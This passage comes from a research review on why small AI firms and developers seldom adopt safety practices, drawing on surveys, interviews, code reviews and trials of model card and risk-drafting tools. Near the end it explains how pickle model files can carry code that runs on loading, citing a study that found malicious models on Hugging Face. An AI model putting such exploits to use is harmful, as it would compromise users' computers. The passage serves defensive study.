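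The web and API comparisons in the two voting tests used this approach to check a provider's safeguards, and PIRG did a less formal version with toys. The agent indexes cannot separate the explanations, because their researchers read documents but did not run safety tests on the products. Reviews of public code, such as the one by Dai and colleagues, can find a safeguard but cannot show that it works, while product tests have the opposite limitation. A researcher who read a product's code and settings and then tested it could tell a missing classifier from a bad one. For private products, this needs the company's cooperation, and a small firm that has installed no safeguards has little reason to agree.

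## What small firms report in surveys

Surveys can reach private firms and cover practices outsiders can't observe, such as staff training and supplier checks. In surveys that compare firms by size, small firms report fewer safeguards than large ones, though the gap ranges from slight to fourfold. Far more firms rate themselves highly on responsible AI than report the practices it consists of. Surveys provide much less evidence on published safety tools. In the most detailed survey, 17% of organisations said they had the US government's AI risk framework in place, but the survey did not cover red-teaming or content filters.

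### Small firms and large ones

For *Ethical AI development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed 225 AI start-ups between January and March 2021. When asked "Does your firm have a set of ethical AI principles?", 58% answered yes. The share was about 75% among start-ups with more than 50 employees and 60% among smaller ones. Both figures are above 58%, so the breakdown by size must leave out some firms. After controlling for other differences, the researchers found that having fewer than 11 employees had no clear effect on whether a start-up had principles.

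Principles are easy to adopt, so the survey also covered what firms had given up for them. Of the 93 start-ups with principles in the main analysis, 37 had turned down business because of them and 33 had stopped using some training data. In a later survey of 376 start-ups, 59% had principles, almost the same share as in the earlier survey, and 36% had sought expert advice on ethics. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) describes principles as a weak signal, because start-ups that had them did not raise more money, while those that took costly steps did.

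Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers practices in much more detail. The research company surveyed 418 organisations in April and May 2025, with sponsorship from Australia's National AI Centre, a government body. All had at least 20 employees and were using AI or introducing it. The company asked managers "Has your organisation done any of the following?" and showed them 45 practices. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees had implemented 13 on average, and those with 1,000 or more had implemented 16. The index also scores each organisation out of 100, but the counts are the better measure because the scores include half marks for planned practices.

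The difference of three practices is small compared with the variation among firms of similar size. Nine percent of the smaller organisations were in the index's top category, whose members averaged 32 or 33 practices, while 16% of the largest were in the bottom category, whose members averaged four or five.

UK government statistics show wider gaps. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had practices to manage the cyber security risks of AI, or about 7% of all businesses. The 24% may understate how many AI users have safeguards, because it includes firms that are only considering AI and have less need of them. The survey's summary does not break this figure down by firm size, but it does for some related practices.

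| Survey | What firms reported | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessen and colleagues | Ethical AI principles | 60% (under 50 staff) | 75% (over 50) |
| Fifth Quadrant | Responsible AI practices, out of 45 | 13 (20–99 staff) | 16 (1,000 or more) |
| DSIT | Reviews of cyber risks from immediate suppliers | 12% (micro), 22% (small) | 48% (large) |
| DSIT | Formal plan for cyber incidents | 21% (micro) | 76% (large) |

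The Australian index excludes micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, so it would leave out Hearthline, the invented five-person firm with the tenant chatbot. If the UK pattern also holds for AI, the index probably understates how far behind the smallest firms are.

Two surveys ask about specific precautions but cover only small and medium-sized firms, so they allow no comparison with large ones. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* draws on a late-2024 survey of more than 5,000 firms in seven countries. Of those using generative AI, a third or fewer were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into legal issues. The National AI Centre's monthly tracker surveys at least 400 Australian firms. About half of those using AI check its output before it affects customers, but far fewer tell customers about AI or give them a formal way to complain (Leaver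 2026, *AI adoption insights*).

### The NIST framework, impact assessments and red-teaming

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a free, voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. When Fifth Quadrant asked Australian organisations which standards or guidelines they "currently have in place", 17% chose the NIST framework. Australia's AI Ethics Principles were the most common choice, at 46%. The NIST framework may well be more popular among American firms.

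The survey does not report use of the framework by organisation size, but its index categories allow a rough estimate. Use rose from 3% of organisations in the bottom category to 38% in the top one. If use depended only on category, about 15% of organisations with 20 to 99 employees would have the framework in place, compared with about 19% of the largest organisations.

It is unclear what having a framework "in place" involves. In the bottom category, 81% of organisations said they had at least one standard or set of guidelines in place, though they had implemented only four or five of the 45 practices. Some may have adopted a document without doing much of what it recommends.

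Overall, 30% of organisations used impact assessments, which examine how an AI system affects people and society, compared with 4% of those in the bottom category. A third had carried out safety risk assessments, including technical reviews and audits.

None of the 45 practices is red-teaming. The closest are those safety assessments and "regular rigorous testing", which 34% had done. But the full wording of the second refers to whether models perform consistently, and a chatbot can pass such a test without anyone having tried to make it misbehave. An organisation that did red-team its products would probably have chosen at least one of the two options, so the true rate of red-teaming is likely well below a third. The use of content filters is harder to estimate. Among organisations using generative AI, 47% said they had measures to manage its risks, but these could be anything from a safety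 classifier to a paragraph in the staff handbook.

### Confidence and practice

Managers surveyed for the Australian index also rated their organisation's performance on AI from 0 to 10 in 13 areas. The table compares the share who gave 8 or more with the share who had implemented the most similar practice on the list.

| Area | Rated 8 to 10 | Most similar practice | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
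| Human oversight | 58% | Letting people intervene in critical AI decisions | 37% |
| Monitoring | 56% | Ongoing auditing and performance monitoring | 31% |
| Testing | 54% | Regular, rigorous testing | 34% |
| Staff training | 54% | Required training for developers and deployers | 24% |
| Openness about AI use | 54% | Informing staff, customers and others | 41% |
| Record-keeping | 52% | Structured records of AI use | 32% |
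| Risk management | 51% | Impact assessments | 30% |

Most of the gaps are between 20 and 25 percentage points. Fifth Quadrant pairs some of the answers differently. Its gap for human oversight is 35 points because it counts only controls designed for self-learning or autonomous systems, which many firms may not need. For record-keeping, it counts documentation of AI development, which 49% had, so the gap almost disappears. It also reports a gap of 33 points for testing and monitoring, although its own figures average about 23.

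Some gap is expected because a rating and a checklist measure different things. A firm that uses AI only to draft marketing emails, for example, could reasonably rate its risk management highly without having done an impact assessment. But a similar gap appears between two questions that are nearly the same. 80% of managers agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI systems, while 36% selected a formal process for challenging AI decisions from a list of practices they had developed. Some of the others may have had an informal process, such as an email address for complaints, but this is unlikely to explain the whole 44-point gap.

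The gap most likely arises because people readily agree with a favourable statement, while a list of specific practices makes them think about what they have done. The managers also had reason to rate their organisations generously, since all of them were responsible for the AI strategy or had significant influence over it. Some may not know what good practice involves. After the 2024 edition found a similar gap, Steve Nuttall, a director of Fifth Quadrant, told Western Independent (2024) that firms had not been properly exposed to the practical steps. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, cites a similar gap in an earlier edition, in which 82% of businesses believed they practised responsible AI but less than 24% had concrete measures.

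The checklist answers may be inflated too. The most common practice, at 49%, was comprehensively documenting how the organisation's AI was developed, including the model's architecture and training, but only 34% of organisations developed AI internally. Some others had commissioned a system from a software company, but it would be surprising if nearly everyone who built or commissioned AI had documented it so thoroughly. Some managers may have been thinking of their supplier's documents.

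People seem to rate themselves more modestly when they want to learn something from their answers. After the index came out, nearly 250 organisations chose to assess themselves with an online version in return for a tailored report. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that they rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average. Managers in the original survey had given themselves 7.4 on a similar question, although the two groups had almost identical index scores, 44 and 43.

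### Who replies

Fifth Quadrant treats the matching scores as evidence that 44 is a fair estimate of the national score. But the two groups reported different practices. Among the organisations that assessed themselves, 53% had engaged their leadership on responsible AI, compared with 28% in the original survey, while fewer had reviewed their data and algorithms for bias (32% against 41%). Neither group was a random sample, since one volunteered and the other came from a commercial panel of people who answer business surveys online.

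Estimates of AI use show most clearly how much survey results can depend on the sample. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports on 2,018 small and medium-sized firms that the OECD reached through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, 61% of which used AI. Official statistics for 2025, which Inc. Arabia quotes, give 17% for small businesses and 30% for medium-sized ones.

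The paper states that its sample is not representative. Its results also give every country equal weight, so the 23 replies from the United States count for as much as the 1,376 from Japan. Of these firms, 46% had minimal digital security measures or none. This finding is still informative because the firms were comfortable enough with technology to sell or trade online, so the sample's bias probably lowers this figure.

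Low response rates raise the same concern about the start-up surveys. Bessen and colleagues received replies from only 6% of the start-ups they contacted, and Impink from 8%. A founder who has written ethical principles is probably more willing to answer questions about them. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the age and location of the firms that replied, but could not adjust for the founders' interest in ethics.

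The OECD's workforce survey and the UK cyber security survey are more trustworthy on this point, because both aim to represent all firms of the relevant sizes. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), the technical report on the previous UK edition, describes random sampling that included micro businesses. These two surveys also give some of the lowest figures. In the Australian index, 48% of organisations using generative AI had policies or guidelines on it, compared with a third or less in the OECD's survey of smaller firms. Part of that difference may be real, since the surveys cover different countries, years and firm sizes.

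### What respondents may not know

Even an honest respondent may not know which safeguards a product has. Bianchini and colleagues describe a sample in which 76% of the firms using AI relied on simple, ready-made tools for isolated tasks. If a survey asked these firms whether they used a safety classifier, many would answer no even when their supplier runs one, so the survey would undercount the products that have one.

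Customers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a product's optional filter is on when nobody has switched it on. Few firms check their vendors' products. In the Australian index, 21% of organisations had assessed a vendor's claims about the performance of an AI model whose workings they could not see. About two-thirds of organisations used vendors' systems, so even if all the checks came from those organisations, fewer than a third of them had made one.

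UK cyber security data suggest that firms often have the safeguards a scheme requires without knowing about the scheme. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for firms with five kinds of basic technical control. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, but only 17% had heard of the scheme and 5% held the certificate. IT suppliers may have set up some of the controls, since 44% of micro businesses use an outside cyber security provider. A survey that asked only about the certificate would miss most of the firms that have these controls. AI surveys that ask firms about the NIST framework by name could undercount safeguards in the same way.

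A firm's answers can also depend on who fills in the survey. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of AI development teams, found that people differed in their familiarity with ethics principles and governance initiatives. At Hearthline, the founder who chose Llama Guard would say that the chatbot has a safety classifier, while the engineer who switched it off would say that it doesn't.

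### Where surveys clash with code and model hubs

In the Australian index, 25% of organisations said they had publicly reported on the limits, capabilities and appropriate uses of their AI systems. Developers had documented limitations for only about 17% of Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because most of the Australian organisations buy AI and may publish such information on their own websites. For publicly released models, the Hugging Face data are more reliable because anyone can check the model cards.

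The 34% who reported regular, rigorous testing can't be assumed to do red-teaming. Dai and colleagues reviewed popular agent projects and found that only 5% had tests that simulate deliberate attacks. Their code review is better evidence than the survey figure of how rare such tests are in public projects. A survey could reveal more about the red-teaming that firms do privately if it asked what they attacked, how often, and what they changed as a result.

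For human oversight, the survey figure is lower than the figure from code. About 37% of organisations said they had a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions, while 92% of the relevant agent projects had some form of approval or authorisation before sensitive actions. The two figures measure different things, since software can have an approval feature without any employee having the authority to overrule a decision. Code is better evidence of whether the feature exists, but only someone inside the firm can say whether an employee has that authority.

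Surveys are also the best available source on staff training, internal rules and checks on suppliers, which may leave no public trace. Firms have reasons to exaggerate all three, so low figures are more believable than high ones. Only 21% of organisations claim to have assessed their vendors' promises, which is fairly strong evidence that most have not. Although 84% agree that their AI systems are designed to be safe, this is very little evidence that the systems are safe.

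## Why small teams do not adopt, according to interviews

In interviews, developers say they leave safety resources unused because they lack time and money, don't know what to measure, or find that the tools don't suit their team. Some think the work is somebody else's job, see no reward for it, or fear that admitting a model's limits will invite blame. None of these reasons fully explains the pattern of adoption. A shortage of money and skill explains why small teams seldom red-team, but not why they drop licence terms they could copy in a minute. The lack of reward explains more, because it discourages easy precautions as well as difficult ones.

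### Whom the researchers interviewed

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Fourteen of them fine-tuned models, and they worked in companies, in universities or on their own. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 people who build software on existing models, then surveyed another 86. Five of the 16 worked in small organisations and one worked on open-source projects.

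Two older studies are still useful because of who took part. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups. Seven worked at organisations in the lowest of four resource bands, where organisations generally had fewer than 15 employees. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities.

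These samples are small and probably lean towards people who care about the subject. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users, and 13 gave interviews. Tang and colleagues sought out developers of popular models, and acknowledge that people who volunteer to discuss documentation may care more about it than most. Several companies declined to talk to Hopkins and Booth, saying they didn't do machine learning, although some of them advertised it on their websites. A firm that doesn't think of itself as an AI developer is unlikely to look for AI safety tools, so interviews probably understate how often small teams don't use these tools because they haven't heard of them.

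Awareness and use of responsible AI tools may be growing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, many participants had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them, while in studies since 2023, many already used such tools. But only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia, and few focused on start-ups.

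People may also misjudge their own motives, or say they had no time because they don't want to admit to an interviewer that they didn't care. Each explanation therefore needs checking against what developers do.

### Time, money and staff

One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees said, "since we are a small company, we don't have a big budget". Another, at a medium-sized organisation, had no safety specialist to consult. In the survey, 74% agreed that a lack of money and time made it hard to deal with AI failures, and 83% said the same of a lack of staff. But even the lowest-rated challenge, the trade-off between safety and performance, had 64% agreement, so the survey can't show which shortage matters most.

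Hopkins and Booth describe how a shortage of money limits testing. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce different faults, so large companies often train several versions and release the best. A pet-care start-up could afford to train only one version, and the model's performance sometimes dropped unpredictably after an update. The firm kept records of every version of its model and data, but only because Google had given it free cloud credit. Seven interviewees had trouble hiring people with machine-learning skills. None had an effective way to test for fairness, though one, at a consulting firm, was looking into model cards as a first step.

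*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of product managers, separates practices that one person can manage alone, such as protecting sensitive data, from those that need an organisation's resources, such as audits, bias testing and red-teaming. This fits Dai and colleagues' code review, in which popular AI agents usually had ordinary software tests but rarely tests that simulate attacks. The link is an inference, though, because Gao and colleagues did not study people who build agents, and some of the projects in the code review belong to very large companies.

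Even the most prominent organisations on Hugging Face rarely supplied the full licence text and copyright notice, so a lack of resources is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

Larger firms face the shortage too. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible AI less priority than other development work. Start-ups still seem worse off. In one of the studies, from 2021, people in small businesses understood why testing for bias was useful, but the pressure to survive left little room for it.

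### Not knowing what to measure

Tang and colleagues found that developers tended to document whatever was easiest to measure. One tested his model for gender, race and age bias with FairFace, a standard set of test images, because it was easy to add to his code and other developers had reported results on it. He left out hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because he rarely saw companies report on them. Another was willing to document reliability but called toxicity and bias "way too hard" because what counts as offensive varies between cultures.

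Small teams also lacked colleagues who could help. One academic developer's group informally tried to provoke bad answers from its model but could not tell how often or in what way the model hallucinated, so its documentation could offer only a general warning. At a company with an ethics team, that team red-teamed the model and helped write the model card's section on bias and risks, the only section the developers had not written themselves.

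This barrier helps explain why model cards cover training far more often than limitations, and why many completed risk sections contain only remarks that would apply to any model.

Generative models have probably made documentation harder. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier research on documentation inside companies, including Chang and Custis (2022), mostly found that people knew what to write but lacked incentives and support. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had built a model that detected empathy in text and could easily say what it was for, but he found this impossible for a language model that people could use for almost anything.

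Some of the difficulty is only perceived, because methods for measuring toxicity across cultures exist. A developer at a start-up selling small, efficient models believed there were benchmarks for bias and hallucination. He was held back by his company's decision to concentrate on efficiency first, not by a lack of skill.

A developer may need some legal knowledge to realise that the licence terms of a base model apply to a new product, but copying those terms takes no further skill.

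### Tools that suit a different team

Small firms might also find published tools unusable because the tools are meant for companies with separate legal, ethics and engineering departments, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most treat ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, which should suit a firm with one engineer. But the same toolkits also include instructions to involve a wider range of people, without covering the organisational work this requires.

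Hearthline, the invented five-person firm with the tenant chatbot, might be able to run a bias test in an afternoon, but it would need far longer to find tenants, a housing lawyer and someone who knows how letting agents discriminate. Hugging Face's model card template raises a similar problem because it calls for a "sociotechnic".

Large companies complain about the tools too. More than 100 studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe them as too abstract for real projects. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives, organisations struggled to apply guidelines from big technology companies because the advice did not match particular stages of development. The difference may be that a larger company can pay someone to adapt a tool. In another study from the review, data scientists and product managers rewrote fairness checklists to fit their work. A firm with nobody to do this is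 more likely to keep the default settings.

Having too many templates to choose from is a weaker explanation, because many developers who use Hugging Face's own template still leave its risk section blank. Hugging Face does acknowledge a "plethora" of documentation tools and templates, and choosing between them might put some people off. In Tang and colleagues' interviews, the objection was more to length. One active contributor disliked having to read "a very long page" before using a model and preferred to experiment with it.

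### Somebody else's job

The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed often thought that answering the questions in responsible AI guidelines was beyond their power, ability or responsibility. Widder and Nafus attribute this to modularity, the practice of building software from ready-made parts so that nobody needs to understand how every part works. In their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explain that modularity makes large systems manageable but splits up the knowledge needed to answer ethical questions. Someone who fine-tunes a model may not know what was in the original training data or where customers will use the result.

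Developers pass responsibility both up and down the supply chain. An open-source developer told Gao and colleagues that many people choose Meta's models, and said, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees saw no need to report bias when the training data were public, and guessed that other people might be checking for it. The start-up developer with the efficient models advised users in the documentation to check the quality again for their own purpose.

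Both positions are partly reasonable, since Meta can afford more testing than an individual and a deployer knows the final use best. The problem arises when each relies on the other to test. Tests of a base model may also be a poor guide to how a derivative behaves. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their base models to produce toxic content.

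Five of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees thought a biased model could be safe because a human, often the user, would make the final judgement. Hopkins and Booth found this worrying because experiments have shown that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better without it.

The belief that someone else is responsible fits several findings about adoption. Model cards for derivative models are much shorter than the parent models' cards, and makers of AI agents say more about the underlying model's safety than about their own product's. The belief could also explain the missing licence terms, if developers think the terms belong to a component that isn't theirs.

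Another interviewee, who develops models for creative writing, suggested a more self-interested reason. This developer wanted "a really broad MIT-style license" so that a model's owner would not be responsible for what others did with it. Such a wish would help explain why permissive licences so often replace restrictive ones further down the chain, but the GitHub records would look the same if developers chose MIT out of habit.

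### Little reward and some risk

Even developers who did safety work reported little interest in it. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had documented ethical considerations at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another's team had red-teamed its model and removed content from the training data when the owners objected. Users mostly told him that the section on this was good but that "they don't find it necessary". The creative-writing developer's users tended to skip the documentation and ask him questions on Discord, a chat service. Similarly, the Hugging Face discussions that Liu and colleagues sampled hardly ever mentioned bias.

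According to Hopkins and Booth, teams often use accuracy figures to satisfy investors, and may therefore put off collecting more diverse data.

Better evidence comes from firms that behaved differently when their incentives changed. The start-up developer who told users of his open models to do their own checks said his company tested models for paying customers much more extensively. FoloToy's teddy bear improved within weeks of OpenAI suspending the company. A lack of skill or money can't fully explain why either firm otherwise did less, since both did more when they had a reason to. Incentives may not fully explain the difference either, because a paying customer also has a specific use to test for, which makes testing easier.

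Deng and colleagues' review found that teams put more effort into responsible AI when customers asked for it or regulation required it. But regulation may affect small firms less. Eight of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees said that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had not substantially affected their work. A large listed company in the same study had spent over six months of engineering time complying with the GDPR.

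Safeguards can also frustrate a firm's customers. An interviewee from a small organisation told Gao and colleagues that more safety usually meant giving up some usefulness or efficiency. Hearthline's users complained about slow replies, but its tenants would not have asked the company to restore Llama Guard. A safety classifier annoys customers immediately when it delays replies or wrongly blocks messages, while nobody sees the harm it prevents.

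Some developers saw a different risk in disclosure. When Tang and colleagues asked one developer why his documentation didn't describe limitations in detail, he replied, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Some withheld details of their training data because it included copyrighted material. Others worried that describing appropriate uses might make them accountable for misuse. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to make clear it wasn't liable, because "we just provide the files".

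Fear of blame helps explain why some risk sections are missing and others are copied, but it doesn't explain much else. A developer who fears liability should want to keep a list of banned uses, since the list shifts blame for misuse to the user. That developer also has a reason to install a safety classifier, which makes an embarrassing failure less likely and doesn't require the firm to admit anything in public.

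### When a small team is right not to bother

Some developers have good reasons not to adopt a safety tool. A student who uploads a model to learn how uploading works would waste her time red-teaming it if nobody downloads it. A safety classifier would have nothing to catch in an office tool that sorts invoices into ten categories for a clerk to check, because the tool can't produce abuse or instructions for making weapons. The creative-writing developer left standard benchmark results out of his model card for a similar reason, since a mathematics test is a poor measure of how well a model tells stories.

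Sometimes the best precaution is not to use AI. A property company that Hopkins and Booth interviewed was willing to automate quality checks but had decided not to automate valuations. Its technology chief thought the company would never have enough data and that a property's value depended partly on human judgement. In a survey of safety tool use, the company might seem less responsible than a competitor that had automated its valuations and written a model card.

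Developers usually judge the risk of their own systems, and they have an interest in finding it low. Hopkins and Booth accept that a system that appraises homes can do more harm than one that ranks "cool" shirts, but they call this reasoning a slippery slope. Even a shirt ranking could consistently put minority-owned brands at the bottom. An executive at a healthcare start-up called its diagnostic model's errors "low risk" because a bad one might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, but Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might disagree.

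A fairer test is who would suffer from a mistake and whether they could notice and correct it. The clerk can see that an invoice is in the wrong category, but a patient can't easily tell that a cheaper procedure would have been enough. The answer can change over time, for instance if the student's model becomes popular or the firm starts selling its invoice tool to hospitals.

Low risk is also a better excuse for skipping difficult precautions than easy ones. The student could still write "test upload, not evaluated" on her model card and keep the base model's licence. Hearthline has much less of an excuse, because if its chatbot steers a family with children away from a flat, the family will probably never know the flat was available.

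## Experiments and platform changes that raised adoption

Developers say they skip safety work because it takes time and nobody rewards it. Adoption should rise if the work benefits them or if software does it for them. The evidence is stronger for the second approach. An experiment on whether better model cards attract downloads had mixed results, and tools that help people write about risk have had only small trials. But an unsafe file format has become rare among new popular models on Hugging Face, probably because common software stopped using it by default.

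### Do better model cards bring more downloads?

*What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment on 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging 597 words. The team published 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls.

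Some models get far more downloads than others, so the researchers divided each model's weekly downloads by its own average before the change. They then fitted this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

Y is a model's adjusted downloads. "Treated" is 1 for models with a new card and 0 for controls, and "After" is 1 for the weeks after publication and 0 for the weeks before. β₀ is the controls' starting level, and β₁ is any difference between the two groups at the start. Because of the adjustment, β₀ should be about 1 and β₁ about 0. β₂ is the change among the controls, which captures anything that affected all models, such as a general rise in use of the site. β₃, the additional change among models with new cards, is the estimated effect of the cards. The method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change among the controls from the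 change among the models with new cards.

Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while their controls showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%), slightly less than the 2.4% rise among their controls, so the new cards had no visible effect on downloads of these models.

Thanksgiving is a poor explanation for the difference between the batches. The researchers suggest that it may have hidden an effect among the 26 models, because people download fewer models over the holiday. But it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both publication dates, and the controls went through the same holiday.

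Together, the batches are weak evidence that documentation makes a model more popular. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%. Weighting each batch by the precision of its estimate reduces this to about 3%, close to the rise among the controls for the larger batch. The smaller batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular that month could account for much of its 29% rise.

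The experiment also can't show which part of a card attracted users, if any did. Adding instructions for running the model might increase downloads, for example, while describing its biases has no effect. In the 2026 study by Wu and colleagues, card length was the most useful of 26 features for predicting which models were popular. But popular models' cards also had more code examples and links to papers and GitHub, and developers may have improved the cards after the models became popular.

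The experiment is more informative about how long it takes to write model cards. Each card took 40 minutes on average, so writing one for each of the top 5,000 models would take at most 3,333 hours, or about two years' work for one person, and less in practice because many of those models already have good cards. Covering all 2.67 million repositories on the hub in February 2026 would take one person about 1,000 years of work. There would be little reason to do that, because models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads in October 2022. A hub could improve the documentation of most of what people use by concentrating on popular models.

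Forty minutes is enough time to describe a model but seldom enough to test it. An employee at Hearthline, the hypothetical five-person firm with the tenant chatbot, could have written a model card from what the firm already knew. The card would not have revealed that the chatbot steers families with children away from certain flats, because nobody had checked for that.

### Prompting developers as they write

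Hugging Face has long encouraged documentation by publishing instructions and labelling every model's README file a "model card". *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) compared 132 documents using 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original model card proposal. Fifty came from popular models on Hugging Face, 28 from companies, 24 from GitHub projects that had chosen the model card format, and 30 from GitHub projects that didn't mention model cards.

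Company cards scored highest on 11 questions and GitHub model cards on eight. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as the GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards. The researchers found only one Hugging Face card that discussed bias or ethics.

The label and instructions alone therefore seem to have achieved little. The better scores for companies and GitHub don't show that their methods are better, because the researchers had searched there for people who had chosen to write a model card. Even so, fewer than 10% of all the documents explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or reported a measurement of one.

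Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program many data scientists use to write and run code. DocML shows the sections of a model card beside the code, with a short explanation of each section and links to good examples. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe, and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

The researchers randomly assigned 16 people who had shared models before to work with or without DocML, eight in each group. Everyone first learned about model cards, then did two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose a model and completed its faulty documentation. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card.

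Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One noted which sensitive characteristics the model used and how the model might affect two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity.

This result is encouraging but could easily be chance. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from getting access to DocML until the end of the second task. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, since both groups had just heard about model cards.

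DocML also didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code. Out of 24 possible corrections per group, the group with DocML made nine and the group without it made ten. DocML may have drawn people's attention to neglected subjects without helping them notice mistakes.

### Drafting the risk section

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) goes further than DocML by drafting the text about a model's risks. It draws on 2,672 model cards with unique risk sections and 649 reported AI incidents. The tool finds the cards most similar to the developer's model and incidents involving the same kind of task. GPT-4o then turns these into a list of risks and precautions, matched to four likely uses of the model. Risks rank higher if they affect several of these uses or have already caused harm.

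In a first trial, 50 AI developers each wrote two emails asking a manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot. For one email they used the risk text from a model's existing card, and for the other they used a RiskRAG report on a different model. They rated RiskRAG higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 out of 5, against 3.40) and for offering clear precautions (4.08 against 3.08), and 74% preferred it. They also rated it higher for being easy to understand and relevant to the task, but those differences were not statistically significant.

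A second trial tested how 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals used the information. Each participant chose between two models, read about their risks, and then explained their final choice. They did this twice, once with the existing risk sections and once with the RiskRAG reports. Three of the researchers scored the explanations for the number of risks, the number of precautions and the quality of the argument. Developers and designers wrote significantly better explanations with RiskRAG, while the improvement among media professionals was not significant.

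Better explanations don't necessarily mean better understanding, because someone with a longer list of risks can mention more of them without knowing which matter. The researchers also deliberately chose pairs of models in which neither was clearly the right choice, so the trial couldn't show whether RiskRAG led to better choices.

Changes in confidence don't settle the question either. Developers and media professionals became less sure of their choice after reading about risks, which may mean that they took the risks seriously. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with the other kind of report, but the difference was not significant. A more direct test would be to have readers predict which inputs a model will handle badly, then run the model to check their predictions.

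Developers may also publish the drafts without checking them. In a test of the tool's first stage on well-documented models, its drafts included about 75% of the risks the developers had listed, but only about 20% of the drafted risks were on the developers' lists. The researchers reviewed ten popular models and judged most of the extra risks relevant, so the original cards were probably incomplete. Still, a draft based on other people's models can only suggest what to test. If developers treat it as finished, they will fill blank sections with plausible text about faults nobody has tested for.

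Neither RiskRAG trial measured whether developers published more or better risk sections, and the DocML trial lasted about an hour. These tools may help people who are already writing documentation, but there is no evidence yet that they would lead others to start.

### What made model files unsafe

Changes to file formats have had a much larger effect on adoption than changes to documentation. Many developers have shared their models as pickle files, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object, and these can run almost any function on the user's computer. An attacker can add an instruction that deletes files or steals passwords as soon as someone loads the model.

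In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) added a harmless instruction to copies of model files from Hugging Face to test whether it would run. It ran in 7,646 of the 8,058 files saved with the usual pickle-based method of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. Most of the failures occurred because the researchers' setup was missing software. They also monitored 12,973 models as they loaded and found 14 malicious ones, nine of which contained code meant to give an outsider control of the user's computer. Several of the others seemed to have been made by people trying out the technique.

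Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header listing the name, type and shape of each block of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions to run, so this kind of attack is impossible. But the format can't store the model's architecture or training state, and some models need those.

### How the safer format spread

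Hugging Face and two partners planned the change in stages, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. They would check that the format worked, have its security audited, build it into Hugging Face's Transformers library, and then make it the default. Many developers use Transformers to load and save models. According to the release notes in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.35.0*, version 4.30.0 began loading a safetensors file whenever a repository contained one. Version 4.35.0, released in November 2023, began saving PyTorch models in the format automatically.

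Hugging Face offered a tool that converted existing models. Anyone could enter the address of a public model, and a bot would send the model's owner a request to add the converted file, which the owner only had to accept.

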